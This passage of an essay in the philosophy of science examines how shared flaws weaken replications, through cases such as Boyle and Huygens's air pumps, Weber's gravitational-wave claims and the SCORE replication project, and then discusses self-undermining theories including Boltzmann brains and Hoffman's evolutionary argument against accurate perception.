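A failed replication is harder to interpret when the method has changed. Frances Rauscher first reported that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability. When other psychologists could not confirm this, she answered that they had tested the wrong kind of spatial ability. She might have been right, so they had to do more experiments to find out.

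### Fifty years of the same mistake

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate some items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like, because they want to feel that they chose well. Many laboratories replicated the result over the next five decades.

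Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that this pattern can appear even if nobody's tastes change, because a choice also reveals what a person already preferred. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, compare the mistake in the simplest of these experiments to the one people make in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which most people overlook what an earlier choice reveals.

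Suppose someone ranks red, blue and green sweets in a fixed order, and all six orders are equally likely. She picks red over blue. That leaves three possible orders: red, blue, green; red, green, blue; and green, red, blue. Green comes ahead of blue in two of the three, so if she now has to choose between them, there is a two-in-three chance that she will pick green. It will look as if rejecting the blue sweet had put her off it.

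Every laboratory that ran this experiment would get the same two-thirds, so repeating it could not expose the mistake. One remedy is to have some participants choose only after they have given both ratings, so that the choice can't have caused any change between them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw and still found an effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations. The psychologists had probably been right about choice, but the flawed experiments were poor evidence for it. (The critics slipped too. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general proof is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be saved.)

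### What ten results are worth

Suppose n laboratories measure the same quantity. Each result has variance σ², and the correlation between any two results is r. The variance of their sum is nσ², plus rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

Variance of the mean = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the results are correlated because all the laboratories share one error, r is the proportion of the variance that comes from that error. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of the variance of a single result:

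| Correlation r | 10 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, ten results are worth about as much as five independent ones, and no number of further results will bring the variance below 0.1, the level ten independent results would have reached. When the correlation is 1, the results from the other nine laboratories don't reduce the variance at all.

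A matched deception is like this last case. Ordinary scatter in the readings still averages out, but if the first flask was simulated, so were all the others, and every replication has the same error.

Suppose the chemist runs her catalyst experiment ten times, and each result favours T1, the theory that the catalyst works, over T2 by 4 to 1. If the results are independent, she can multiply the ten ratios together, which takes her odds on T1 over T2 from even to about a million to one. The odds that she is in a matched deception do not change, because each result was as likely there as in an ordinary laboratory.

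A shared flaw in her procedure is a much more practical worry. Say she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that something in her method, such as a contaminated flask, makes the reaction fast in 80 per cent of runs whether or not the catalyst works. Then ten fast reactions give her odds of only about 100 to 1 in favour of T1. An eleventh run by the same method would hardly change that figure, but one favourable result from a method that can't share the flaw would raise it to about 400 to 1. So her next run should use a different method.

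### Huygens's water

Replication became a practical problem for experimenters in the 1660s, when hardly anyone could build an air pump. Robert Boyle's pump, which Robert Hooke designed, drew the air out of a glass vessel so that people could see what happened to things inside. According to *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985), Boyle and his colleagues did not accept what one man had seen alone as a matter of fact, so they performed experiments in front of witnesses at the Royal Society. Boyle also described his trials in enough detail for absent readers to picture them, which Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls "virtual witnessing". Most readers had no other way to check. Boyle later wrote that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two other pumps that worked.

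One of his experiments tested whether air pressure holds up the liquid in a barometer. He filled a four-foot glass tube with water, stood it upside down in a dish of water and put it in the pump. As he removed the air, the water in the tube fell to about a foot, as it should if the air had been holding it up.

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens built his own pump in 1661 and at first got similar results. Then he left the water under the pump until it stopped bubbling, and tried again. This time the water did not fall at all. If he let in a small bubble of air, it fell. Huygens decided that a good pump was one that kept the water up, and that some unknown fluid was involved. Boyle decided that Huygens's pump leaked, and asked Huygens to put a gauge inside, such as a small bladder that would swell as the air around it got thinner.

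Huygens answered that he had done the experiment more than thirty times, which ruled out a fluke but didn't rule out a leak. Nobody in England managed to produce the effect in 1662, and the Society's pump was often out of order. Robert Moray, who passed letters between the two sides, wondered whether English water was different from Dutch water. The English succeeded only in July 1663, after Huygens had come to London. Boyle saw the effect in August, but pointed out that there was still no gauge, so enough air might have remained to hold up three or four feet of water.

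He was probably right about that. Nauenberg repeated both men's experiments with a modern pump, as he reports in *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*. Ordinary water contains dissolved air, which escapes as the pressure drops, collects at the top of the tube and pushes the water down. Huygens had removed this air, so only the water's own weight pulled it down. About 15 per cent of normal air pressure is enough to hold up four feet of water, and Nauenberg argues that the early pumps left at least that much.

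This can't be the full explanation, because Boyle later did a version without a pump. He found that mercury stood at 52 inches in an open room after he removed the air from it, though the atmosphere can support only about 30. Something else must have held up the rest, perhaps the attraction between the liquid and the glass. Shapin and Schaffer list that attraction as a possible cause of Huygens's result, but Nauenberg rejects it for the water.

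The London trials showed that the effect was not limited to one Dutch pump, but they did not establish its cause, because the London pump might have had the same weakness. Boyle and Huygens would have learned more from a good gauge than from another thirty trials.

### Whose experiment was competent?

Huygens took the suspended water as a sign that his pump was good, while Boyle took it as a sign that the pump was bad. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that replication alone can't settle disputes like this, a problem he calls the experimenter's regress. To find out whether an effect is real, you need a properly performed experiment. But experiments take skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has performed one properly is to see whether it gives the right result. If people disagree about what the right result is, the dispute can continue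 indefinitely.

Some experiments avoid this. Collins studied a physicist who had great trouble building a new type of laser, but everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete, so it was always clear when he had succeeded.

Collins's main example of the regress is Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. He used large aluminium bars that a passing wave should set vibrating, and reported about a thousand times as many waves as the theory allowed. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

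Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that the negative results alone did not discredit Weber's claim. Certain scientists also had to work hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. Weber could say that his critics had built poor detectors, and other physicists had criticised five of the six detectors.

Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, replies that the critics could test a detector without first settling whether gravitational waves were reaching it. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars and could detect the pulses, whereas Weber's method of analysis could not. They exchanged data and programs. They also analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method, in case their own method was missing the waves, and still found nothing. Weber had to admit that a programming error had produced false matches between his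 two detectors. He also reported matches between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

A laboratory pulse only simulates a gravitational wave, so a defender of Weber could insist that real waves affect the bar differently. In notes on the Cardiff University website, Collins suggests that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept this kind of test. That seems right, but refusing would not have helped with the four-hour gap. A method that finds matches between records that don't overlap in time will find them whether or not there are any waves. I think Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, although Collins is right that nothing forced physicists to weigh the experiments as they did.

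A failed replication can also count against a claim without being decisive. In a calculation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brian Earp and David Trafimow imagine that a researcher's admirer starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a result is true. Ten other researchers then fail to repeat it. The admirer suspects that some of them made mistakes, so he treats each failure as only somewhat more likely if the result is false than if it is true, and multiplies his odds each time by a number between 0.5 and 0.8. His odds fall to about 0.54 to 1, so he now thinks the result is probably false. The calculation works only if the ten failures don't have a common cause, which is why it mattered that Weber's critics had tried his method as well as their own.

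Collins and Franklin used to insult each other over this case but later wrote about it together. In Franklin and Collins (2016), *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, they agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social side, but still disagree about how to study it. Collins also followed the September 2015 detection of a gravitational wave by much more sensitive instruments. He first thought it was a false alarm, but within three days he was convinced it was real. He nevertheless maintains that when sociologists explain why physicists believed the detection, they should not appeal to its truth.

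The regress is a doubt about experimenters' skill, so it gives no support to global doubt.

### Half of the findings

In recent years researchers have tried to replicate published findings in large numbers. One cause was a 2011 paper in a leading journal, in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence for extrasensory perception. Three independent attempts to replicate his results failed. Four journals, including the one that had published Bem's paper, rejected the report of these failures because it was not original research.

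The best-known early project, published in 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result only 39 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). The largest recent one is SCORE, which involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. Counting by paper, 49 per cent of the findings were replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern. About 40 per cent showed no clear effect, and 10 per cent showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

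The effects also shrank. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the factor under study explained about 1 per cent of the variation instead of 6. Small samples explain little of this, since the typical replication had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions and got figures between 29 and 75 per cent.

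Ordinary causes can produce failures on this scale even when nobody misreads a screen or lies, so the failures need not support a general doubt about human faculties. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Because their samples are small, they detect only 50 of the true ones. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 45 of the 900 false ones will also look true by chance. If journals publish only positive findings, readers will see 95 discoveries, and almost half of them will be false.

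I made up those numbers, but the filter exists. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of reported results were statistically significant. Such a filter also explains why effects shrink, because a weak effect in a small study passes the threshold only when chance has exaggerated it.

Researchers can address each of these causes by using larger samples, publishing their failures, and registering their analysis in advance so that they can't choose whichever version gives a positive result. Doubt about all perception would not lead anyone to these remedies. It would also undermine the figures, because the 49 per cent is informative only if the people who repeated the studies could read their own data correctly.

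On these figures, a reader who knows only that a positive claim appeared in one of these journals should give it roughly an even chance of replicating, which is a far bigger discount than Schwitzgebel's 1 per cent. He shouldn't apply the same discount to the boiling point of ethanol, since SCORE did not test any chemistry. He also shouldn't equate replication with truth. Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication may itself be mistaken, and that an original study and its replication can share a flaw. They think the real problem is overconfidence. A sociologist can now learn from results in her own field the modesty that Hume hoped people would learn from a brief exposure to radical doubt.

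### Other people's word

Almost no one who reads about SCORE will repeat any of its 274 tests. Scientists learn most of what they know from other people. The chemist got 78.4 °C from published tables. She could check that figure, but she couldn't check everything in the tables in a lifetime. To find out whether the compilers were careful, she would mostly have to ask other chemists or read what they had written.

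Experimenters have sometimes accepted a result without replication. In the 1650s, Otto von Guericke demonstrated the first vacuum pump to large audiences in Germany. The pump was so expensive and complicated that others could hardly have copied it, but the historian Friedrich Steinle says nobody doubted the results, probably because so many people had watched.

This trust is reasonable as long as scientists withdraw it when they have a reason. Fraud is one such reason, but known cases are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts retractions at about 400 of the half a million biomedical papers published each year, fewer than half of them for fraud. Some fraud surely goes undetected, but honest mistakes are still a greater risk to the chemist. An independent replication can catch both.

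However, a scientist knows her colleagues only through perception. Boyle was in Essex when the water first stayed up in London, and he learned of it from a letter by Hooke. He had to trust Hooke's eyes, and his own to read the letter. If Boyle had doubted whether Hooke was a careful observer, he could have asked the others who were in the room. If he had doubted all perception at once, he would have had the same reason to doubt their letters as Hooke's.

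## Scientific theories that cast doubt on the observers who hold them

Some cosmologists today have theories that cast doubt on their own observations, whereas nothing in Boyle's physics suggested that his senses, or Hooke's letters, were an illusion. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, describes how physicists can trust their observations, build the best theory they can from them, and then find that the theory implies observations like theirs are almost always worthless. This doubt comes from science itself, so a physicist can't dismiss it as she might dismiss the demon.

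### How a brain could form by chance

In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann explained why gases mix and heat spreads out. Particles have far more disorderly arrangements than orderly ones, so random motion nearly always makes them more disordered. Physicists measure this disorder as entropy. But if a box of gas lasted long enough, its particles would occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement. In 1896, Boltzmann suggested that our whole region of the universe might be a similar chance fluctuation in a cosmos that is otherwise uniform and dead.

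Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in Boltzmann's hypothesis in 1931. Small fluctuations are enormously more common than large ones, so if chance had produced us, we should expect only as much order as an observer needs to exist, not billions of galaxies. Richard Feynman added in his lectures that, on this hypothesis, any part of the world we had not looked at before should be disordered.

The smallest fluctuation capable of observation might be a single brain, complete with memories, in nearly empty space. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Carroll thinks it would form slowly, as stray particles collided by chance and stuck together, and fall apart in much the same way. It might remember a birthday party even if no party took place, because its memories would arise from the same chance collisions as the rest of it. On a planet like ours, brains are much more likely to evolve than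 to form this way. But in a universe that has already run down, chance would first have to produce the planet and its sun, which is far less likely than producing one brain.

Carroll estimates that a brain containing about a gram of matter would form at a rate of roughly e^(−10⁶⁶). This number is so small that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per billion years. In a universe as large and as old as the one we can see, the expected number of such brains is effectively zero. They become common only if the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10⁶⁶) years.

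In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy, in which case the expansion may continue for ever. The stars will burn out and matter will thin out, but quantum theory implies that space will stay very slightly above absolute zero. If space at this temperature fluctuates as a gas does, random fluctuations will go on forming brains long after the last ordinary observer has died. This is a possible consequence of ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, which fits the astronomical data very well.

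A cosmologist who accepts the model cannot show that she isn't a chance fluctuation by pointing to her arms, her office and a telescope that picks up what seem to be microwaves left over from the Big Bang. Chance would produce whole people in offices too, though much more rarely than brains in a void, and the microwaves entering their telescopes would never have come from a Big Bang. In a universe that fluctuates for ever, these people would still outnumber those who came to be in such offices in the ordinary way. She could look again a second later, when a fluctuation should have begun to dissolve. Finding the microwaves still there would rule out some fluctuations, but most observers who remember looking twice would be fluctuations too.

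### Carroll's argument from cognitive instability

Many physicists argue that we would probably be Boltzmann brains in such a universe, that we are not, and that we therefore don't live in one. Carroll thinks this is too quick, because nobody has evidence that she is not a fluctuation with exactly her data. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a cosmologist accepts, on the basis of her data, a theory in which most observers with exactly those data are fluctuations.
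2. Nothing in her data shows that she is one of the exceptions, so she should conclude that she is almost certainly a fluctuation.
3. A fluctuation's memories and its supposed knowledge of physics have no connection with the world beyond its immediate surroundings.
4. So she has no reason to trust the data and the reasoning that led her to the theory.
5. She therefore can't accept the theory and also believe that she has good reason to accept it.

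Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If the theory were true, we would lose our reasons for believing it. He concludes that cosmologists should give it a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

### Page's reply

The physicist Don Page agreed that these theories are cognitively unstable, but argued in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. Chance produces far more disorderly brains than orderly ones, so most Boltzmann brains should have experiences that make no sense. Huemer made a similar point about brains in vats with his 200 random images. Our experience is orderly, which we'd expect if most observers are ordinary but would find very surprising if most are Boltzmann brains.

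Some invented numbers show how this works. Cosmology A has only ordinary observers, and cosmology B adds a trillion fluctuations:

| | Cosmology A | Cosmology B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary observers with the cosmologist's data | 1 | 1 |
| Fluctuated observers | 0 | 1 trillion |
| Fluctuated observers with her data | 0 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a random observer has her data | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a billion |

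If the cosmologist reasons as though she were a random observer, her data are about a million times more probable under A than under B. In that case, she should reject B unless she very strongly favored it to begin with.

This reply is vulnerable because, in the table's cosmology B, 1,000 of the 1,001 observers with exactly her data are fluctuations. Page accepts that in many models the fluctuations exactly like us outnumber the ordinary observers exactly like us. He can still say that she should reject B before she asks which of the 1,001 she is, but only if he assumes that she should reason as though she were drawn at random from *all* observers, including those with nonsensical experiences.

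James Hartle and Mark Srednicki use an example to challenge the assumption that we are randomly selected observers. Suppose biochemists work out that there is an even chance of intelligent life on Jupiter, and that if it exists, there are a trillion Jovians. If Jovians exist, a random observer in the solar system would almost certainly be one. Since we are human, the assumption would make us more than 99 per cent sure that there are no Jovians, although nobody has looked.

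To avoid this, Carroll prefers a rule proposed by Radford Neal, on which an observer takes all her data as given and treats herself as a random member of the group of observers who have those data. Both cosmologies in the table contain someone with the cosmologist's data, so the data no longer favour A. If she began with equal credence in A and B, she still does, and her credence that she is a fluctuation is just under one half. Page's reply is therefore a good one for physicists who accept the broader assumption, but it can't replace Carroll's argument for those who don't.

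### Whether she should count her duplicates

Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield (2024) argue in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* that the cosmologist can believe cosmology B and still be confident that she is an ordinary observer. They assume that she has already answered the traditional sceptic, so she starts with a low credence that she is a fluctuation. If her odds of being one are 1 to 100, the odds would become even only if her data were 100 times more probable for a fluctuation than for an ordinary observer. But a fluctuation could have almost any experience, so her particular orderly data are less probable if she is one. Her odds of being a fluctuation should therefore go down, even if the same data convince her that the universe is full of them.

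One objection is that an observer should worry about being a fluctuation with exactly the data she has. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that her data may well support this hypothesis, just as seeing a cup of coffee supports the hypothesis that you are hallucinating a cup of coffee. It does not follow that you are now more likely to be hallucinating, because the same experience also counts against the hypothesis that you are hallucinating something else.

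This is correct, but in cosmology B it requires her to consider herself far more likely to be the one ordinary observer with her data than any particular one of the 1,000 others. Carroll says a similar proposal "seems like cheating", because it relies on a fact about her that she can't check. The philosopher David Builes also argues against it, and Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, finds his argument powerful. We usually prefer one hypothesis to another because it fits the evidence better or is simpler. Here the hypotheses share the same evidence and the same universe, with the same laws and history. They differ only in which of its inhabitants she is, and simplicity can't settle that.

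The best reply to the brain-in-a-vat scenario doesn't work against Builes's argument. Huemer and Vogel argued that an ordinary world explains our experience better than a vat does, but here a single world contains both the cosmologist and her deluded duplicates, so she can't use that comparison to rule out being one of them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield can answer that she was entitled to trust her senses before she learned any cosmology, and that nothing she has learned removes that entitlement. Whether this is enough depends on how good her original answer to the sceptic was.

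### Evidence that the evidence is bad

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, doubts that these theories are unstable. He imagines that you swallow a pill from a bottle you believe contains aspirin, and then read the label. According to the label, the bottle contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have reason to distrust it, but if you don't believe you have taken the drug, you have no reason to distrust the label, so you seem unable to settle on either belief.

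Elga shows that you aren't. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the label was accurate, that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around and that nothing else could make you misread. You could then see those words only if you had taken Labelscramble, so you should be sure that you have. You can reach this conclusion without trusting your reading of the label, by considering what could have caused it. If you had also thought other mishaps possible, such as a printing error or a different drug, you should conclude that something odd is going on without being sure what.

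Elga treats Boltzmann brains in the same way. If their experiences vary much more than ours do, the cosmologist's data are evidence for a small universe, and she should conclude that her apparent evidence for a vast one is misleading. If that evidence is too strong to dismiss, then other explanations, such as a conspiracy, insanity or being a brain in a vat, also become more credible, and she should not settle on any one of them. She should believe that she is a Boltzmann brain only on assumptions that Elga finds very implausible, and even then she would have a reason to believe it, since her data would be more probable if she were one.

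But Labelscramble leaves your reasoning and your other memories intact, whereas a Boltzmann brain's beliefs about what is probable are as accidental as its memories. Carroll could therefore say that the cosmologist has lost the means to do Elga's calculation. Elga would have to answer that the cosmologist's starting probabilities don't depend on anything she remembers, so bad memories are no reason to give them up. That may be right, but she would also need some assurance that her brain can calculate with them.

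### Rejecting a cosmology because of Boltzmann brains

If Carroll is right, two cosmologists with the same data and the same worries about their telescopes could accept different theories because only one took this doubt seriously. He says that if ΛCDM turns out to predict that most observers are Boltzmann brains, "our job as cosmologists" is to change it or find a better theory.

Carroll discusses several possible changes. Space might decay into a different state before many brains form, and measurements of the Higgs boson suggest that this is conceivable. The decay would destroy all life, but even if it happened often enough to solve the problem, the chance of its reaching the Earth in the next century would be about one in a hundred million. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack argue that there may be no problem to solve, because empty space eventually settles into a quantum state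 that never changes, so no brains form in it. Their argument depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. It may also fail if a region of space has only a finite number of possible states, because such a system keeps returning to states like its earlier ones. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind considered this possibility in 2002 and concluded that fluctuations would make ΛCDM unacceptable.

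Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, applies tests of "cognitive stability" and typicality to ΛCDM. In the usual description, atoms keep their size while space expands. In another description, which physicists sometimes use for calculations, space stays fixed while atoms shrink and their masses grow. Shimon says that no observation could distinguish the two. He calculates that the number of Boltzmann brains is infinite in the first description, because the volume of space grows without limit. In the second, a brain becomes heavier over time and so less likely to form by chance, and he expects fewer than 10⁻⁶⁹ of them in all of history. He concludes that the second description is preferable because an observer who uses it can trust her reasoning.

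This can't be right if both descriptions are of the same universe. The units a physicist chooses can't affect whether a brain forms. Only the ratio of the brain's energy to the energy of the surrounding heat matters, and because that ratio is a pure number, it should be the same in both. In Shimon's calculation the ratio differs, because he lets the mass grow but works out the temperature from a space that does not expand. His paper shows that cosmologists are willing to use cognitive stability to choose between theories, but it gives no good reason to prefer static space.

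### McQueen and Müller

The physicist Markus Müller thinks cosmologists should not reject theories for this reason, because the number of Boltzmann brains has no bearing on what anyone should expect. His theory, Algorithmic Idealism, denies that the physical world is fundamental, while the philosopher Kelvin McQueen believes that it is. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the question in *Realism about the external world*, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents write a paper together so that each has to answer what the other actually thinks.

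Müller's theory begins with self states. Your self state includes everything you are experiencing and remembering now, along with much that you are not conscious of. In the simplest version of the theory, it is a long string of 0s and 1s, which can exist without a brain or a universe. A law sets the probability of each next digit, favouring those that make the string easier to compress. After a million 1s, for example, another 1 is very likely, because a short computer program can print the whole sequence. Müller proves that someone whose states follow this law has a good chance of having experiences that fit a simple world with regular laws, and that the chance is higher for simpler worlds. On this theory, the physical world is a very good summary of what happens to us.

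On this view, there is no fact about whether you are an ordinary person or a Boltzmann brain. Both contain your pattern, but you are neither of them, just as the number five is not the fingers on either hand. You can still ask what will happen to you next. An ordinary afternoon is a much more compressible continuation of your life so far than a blast of random radiation, so you should expect the afternoon, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

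McQueen first objects that it is unclear what these probabilities are probabilities *of*. If a self jumps from one state to the next, your sister's self could jump to an unlikely state while you were talking to her, leaving you talking to someone without a self. The other possibility is that a self is only a series of suitably connected states. People who hold that view usually rely on a continuous body or brain to connect the states, but Müller makes the states independent of both.

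His second objection is that a self state may contain information the observer is unaware of. Müller had earlier given the example of an insect walking towards the edge of a table. Its nervous system may hold enough information to predict a fall that the insect doesn't expect. A Boltzmann brain's state might similarly contain traces of the chaos around it. The brain's destruction would then be predictable, and Müller's law would not make that destruction unlikely.

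Müller answers the first objection by saying that quantum mechanics works well even though physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean, and that his theory needs only states, not selves. He answers the second by saying that almost all Boltzmann brains have no such traces, because the surroundings of a random fluctuation are random too, so nothing in the brain helps to compress what comes next.

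Müller conceded that he has to explain his probabilities more fully, partly because nobody can test them as physicists test quantum mechanics, by repeating an experiment and comparing results. He also conceded that people know only part of their own state, and that he had not said enough about how they should form expectations from that part. Neither he nor McQueen changed his mind about the external world. The paper records no concession by McQueen alone, but he put his name to its statement that these objections call for clarification and do not require Müller to change his basic postulates.

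Müller's reply to the second objection is good if his law is correct, but the law already favours an orderly future, which is what a sceptic would ask him to justify. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends him by arguing that everybody needs a preference of this kind, because without one we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. This makes the Boltzmann brain problem a new example of Hume's question about why the future should resemble the past. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) is more cautious and considers it too strong to say that the theory has eliminated the problem for cosmology.

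### Hoffman and the evolution of perception

Evolutionary biology might also give us a reason to distrust our senses. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that natural selection favours perceptions that help animals survive and reproduce, and that these are almost never accurate. He compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen. A file's icon may be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the file is neither. The icon is useful because it hides what is going on inside the machine. Hoffman thinks that physical objects, and even space and time, are icons of this sort.

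He and his colleagues support this with a result they call the fitness-beats-truth theorem. It compares two strategies for choosing between options, such as two patches of food. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and chooses the patch where that state has the higher payoff. One using the "fitness" strategy chooses the patch whose sensation has the higher average payoff. If there are n possible sensations, and every assignment of payoffs and probabilities counts equally, the chance that the fitness strategy does strictly better is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). That minimum is 50 per cent for 5 sensations and 98 per cent for 101.

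Suppose that 60 per cent of red patches contain ripe fruit worth 5 points and the rest contain worthless fruit, while every blue patch contains fruit worth 4 points. An observer using the truth strategy treats red as ripe and chooses it, for an average of 3 points. An observer using the fitness strategy chooses blue and gets 4.

But the first animal loses because it ignores the 40 per cent chance of worthless fruit. If it kept track of both possibilities accurately, it could calculate the same averages and would choose blue too. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is a poor way to make decisions, which is much less surprising than the claim that accurate perception dies out. It also counts every pattern of payoffs equally, including those in which tiny differences in the world greatly affect an animal's survival. Hoffman is right that payoffs don't always rise steadily,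 since an animal can have too much salt as well as too little, but they aren't random either.

In 2022, Marlene Berke and her colleagues questioned another assumption, that perception serves one goal at a time. A person might want a stick to burn or to fight with. A visual system that showed only how well things burn would be useless in a fight, and our vision doesn't remake itself whenever our plans change. In their evolutionary simulations, the more independent goals a fixed perceptual system had to serve, the closer the fittest systems came to representing the world accurately. This is a strong reply to Hoffman, who argues from the same kind of model, but it can't refute a general sceptic, because the programmers decided what the simulated world was like and which goals mattered in it.

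Hoffman's claim also casts doubt on its own evidence. Biologists learned about natural selection by observing fossils, finches and DNA. If these are only icons, it is unclear why anyone should believe that natural selection shaped our senses. Hoffman replies that his theorem needs only the abstract mathematics of selection, which applies to anything that varies and gets copied, and that bad perception need not make us bad at mathematics. That protects the theorem, but the theorem covers only what would happen *if* selection had shaped our senses, and we have to look at living things to find out whether it did.

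He could also present the argument as a reductio, assuming that biology is right and showing that this leads to an unacceptable conclusion. Quine allowed the sceptic to argue this way. But it would then follow that something in biology or in the theorem's assumptions is wrong, and the assumptions are the obvious place to look.

A milder version of Hoffman's view is stable. Icons change when files change, so fossils could be icons and still carry good information about the past. A biologist could then keep her evidence for evolution, but she would have to concede that perception tells her a great deal about the structure of the world, much as Chalmers says it does for people in a simulation. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis can't be made stable in this way, because a Boltzmann brain's memories carry no information about the past.

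### Whether a self-defeating theory could be true

Carroll admits that a cognitively unstable theory might be true. He recommends assigning it a prior of zero, partly because believing such a theory is "no way to go through life". Nothing guarantees that the universe's inhabitants can find out what it is like. Most observers could be fluctuations even if they can't have good reasons to think so.

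Self-defeat can still remove the reasons to believe a theory. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, point out that physicists learned the laws of physics from records of past experiments. The usual argument for Boltzmann brains starts from those laws and ends by rejecting those records. Rovelli and Wolpert compare this to convicting a man of shooting his friend based on one security video, while hiding a second video that shows a robber doing it. A cosmologist who trusts her records should conclude that she is not a fluctuation, and if she doesn't trust them, she has no reason to believe the laws that predict fluctuations.

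Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, reaches a similar result by separating two kinds of evidence. The primary evidence for an accelerating universe is the brightness of distant exploding stars. A cosmologist's proximal evidence is what she has in front of her, such as a journal article that reports the brightness. Normally the article is a good guide to the stars. But if a theory that makes her a fluctuation is true, the same words would be just as likely whatever the stars had done, so they aren't evidence about the stars and can't support the theory in the usual way.

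None of this is evidence that the theory is false, as Rovelli and Wolpert say themselves. Wolpert, Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst explain why in a longer analysis, *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (2025). They show that the laws governing entropy don't determine the moment at which a physicist should fix the entropy of the universe. She could choose today, the Big Bang or even the year 1000, and to decide she has to rely on her priors and on which of her data she trusts. If she fixes only today's low value, the laws imply that entropy was probably higher yesterday, so that her memories are false. If she instead fixes a very low value at the Big Bang, she gets the history in our textbooks.

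The argument from instability therefore cannot justify a prior of zero. Maggiani reports two objections to such a prior. Matt Kotzen imagines a conspiracy that controls all your evidence, including your evidence about the conspiracy. You could never have good evidence for it, but the hypothesis might still be reasonable and deserve some credence. The other objection comes from an early draft of Elga's paper. Suppose people set out to build a machine that will create vast numbers of deluded simulated minds if its sensors ever detect a nuclear war. If we must give almost no credence to any future in which most observers are deluded, we should be nearly certain of something unbelievable, either that the machine will prevent war or that something will mysteriously stop anyone from building it.

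A cosmologist can decline to believe that she is a Boltzmann brain without relying on that rule. Maggiani suggests that she treat ΛCDM as an effective theory, one that works well within certain limits and should not be trusted outside them. Physicists already treat quantum field theory this way because they expect it to break down at very short distances. Astronomers have tested ΛCDM against about 14 billion years of cosmic history, and Boltzmann brains become a problem only if it still holds after more than 10^(10⁶⁶) years. The cosmologist can use the model to explain the microwaves in her telescope without believing everything it implies about such a remote future. This is sensible advice about any theory, and it doesn't depend on radical doubt about perception. It would no longer help if physicists found a deeper theory that they had good reason to trust over such times and that also predicted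 mostly Boltzmann brains.
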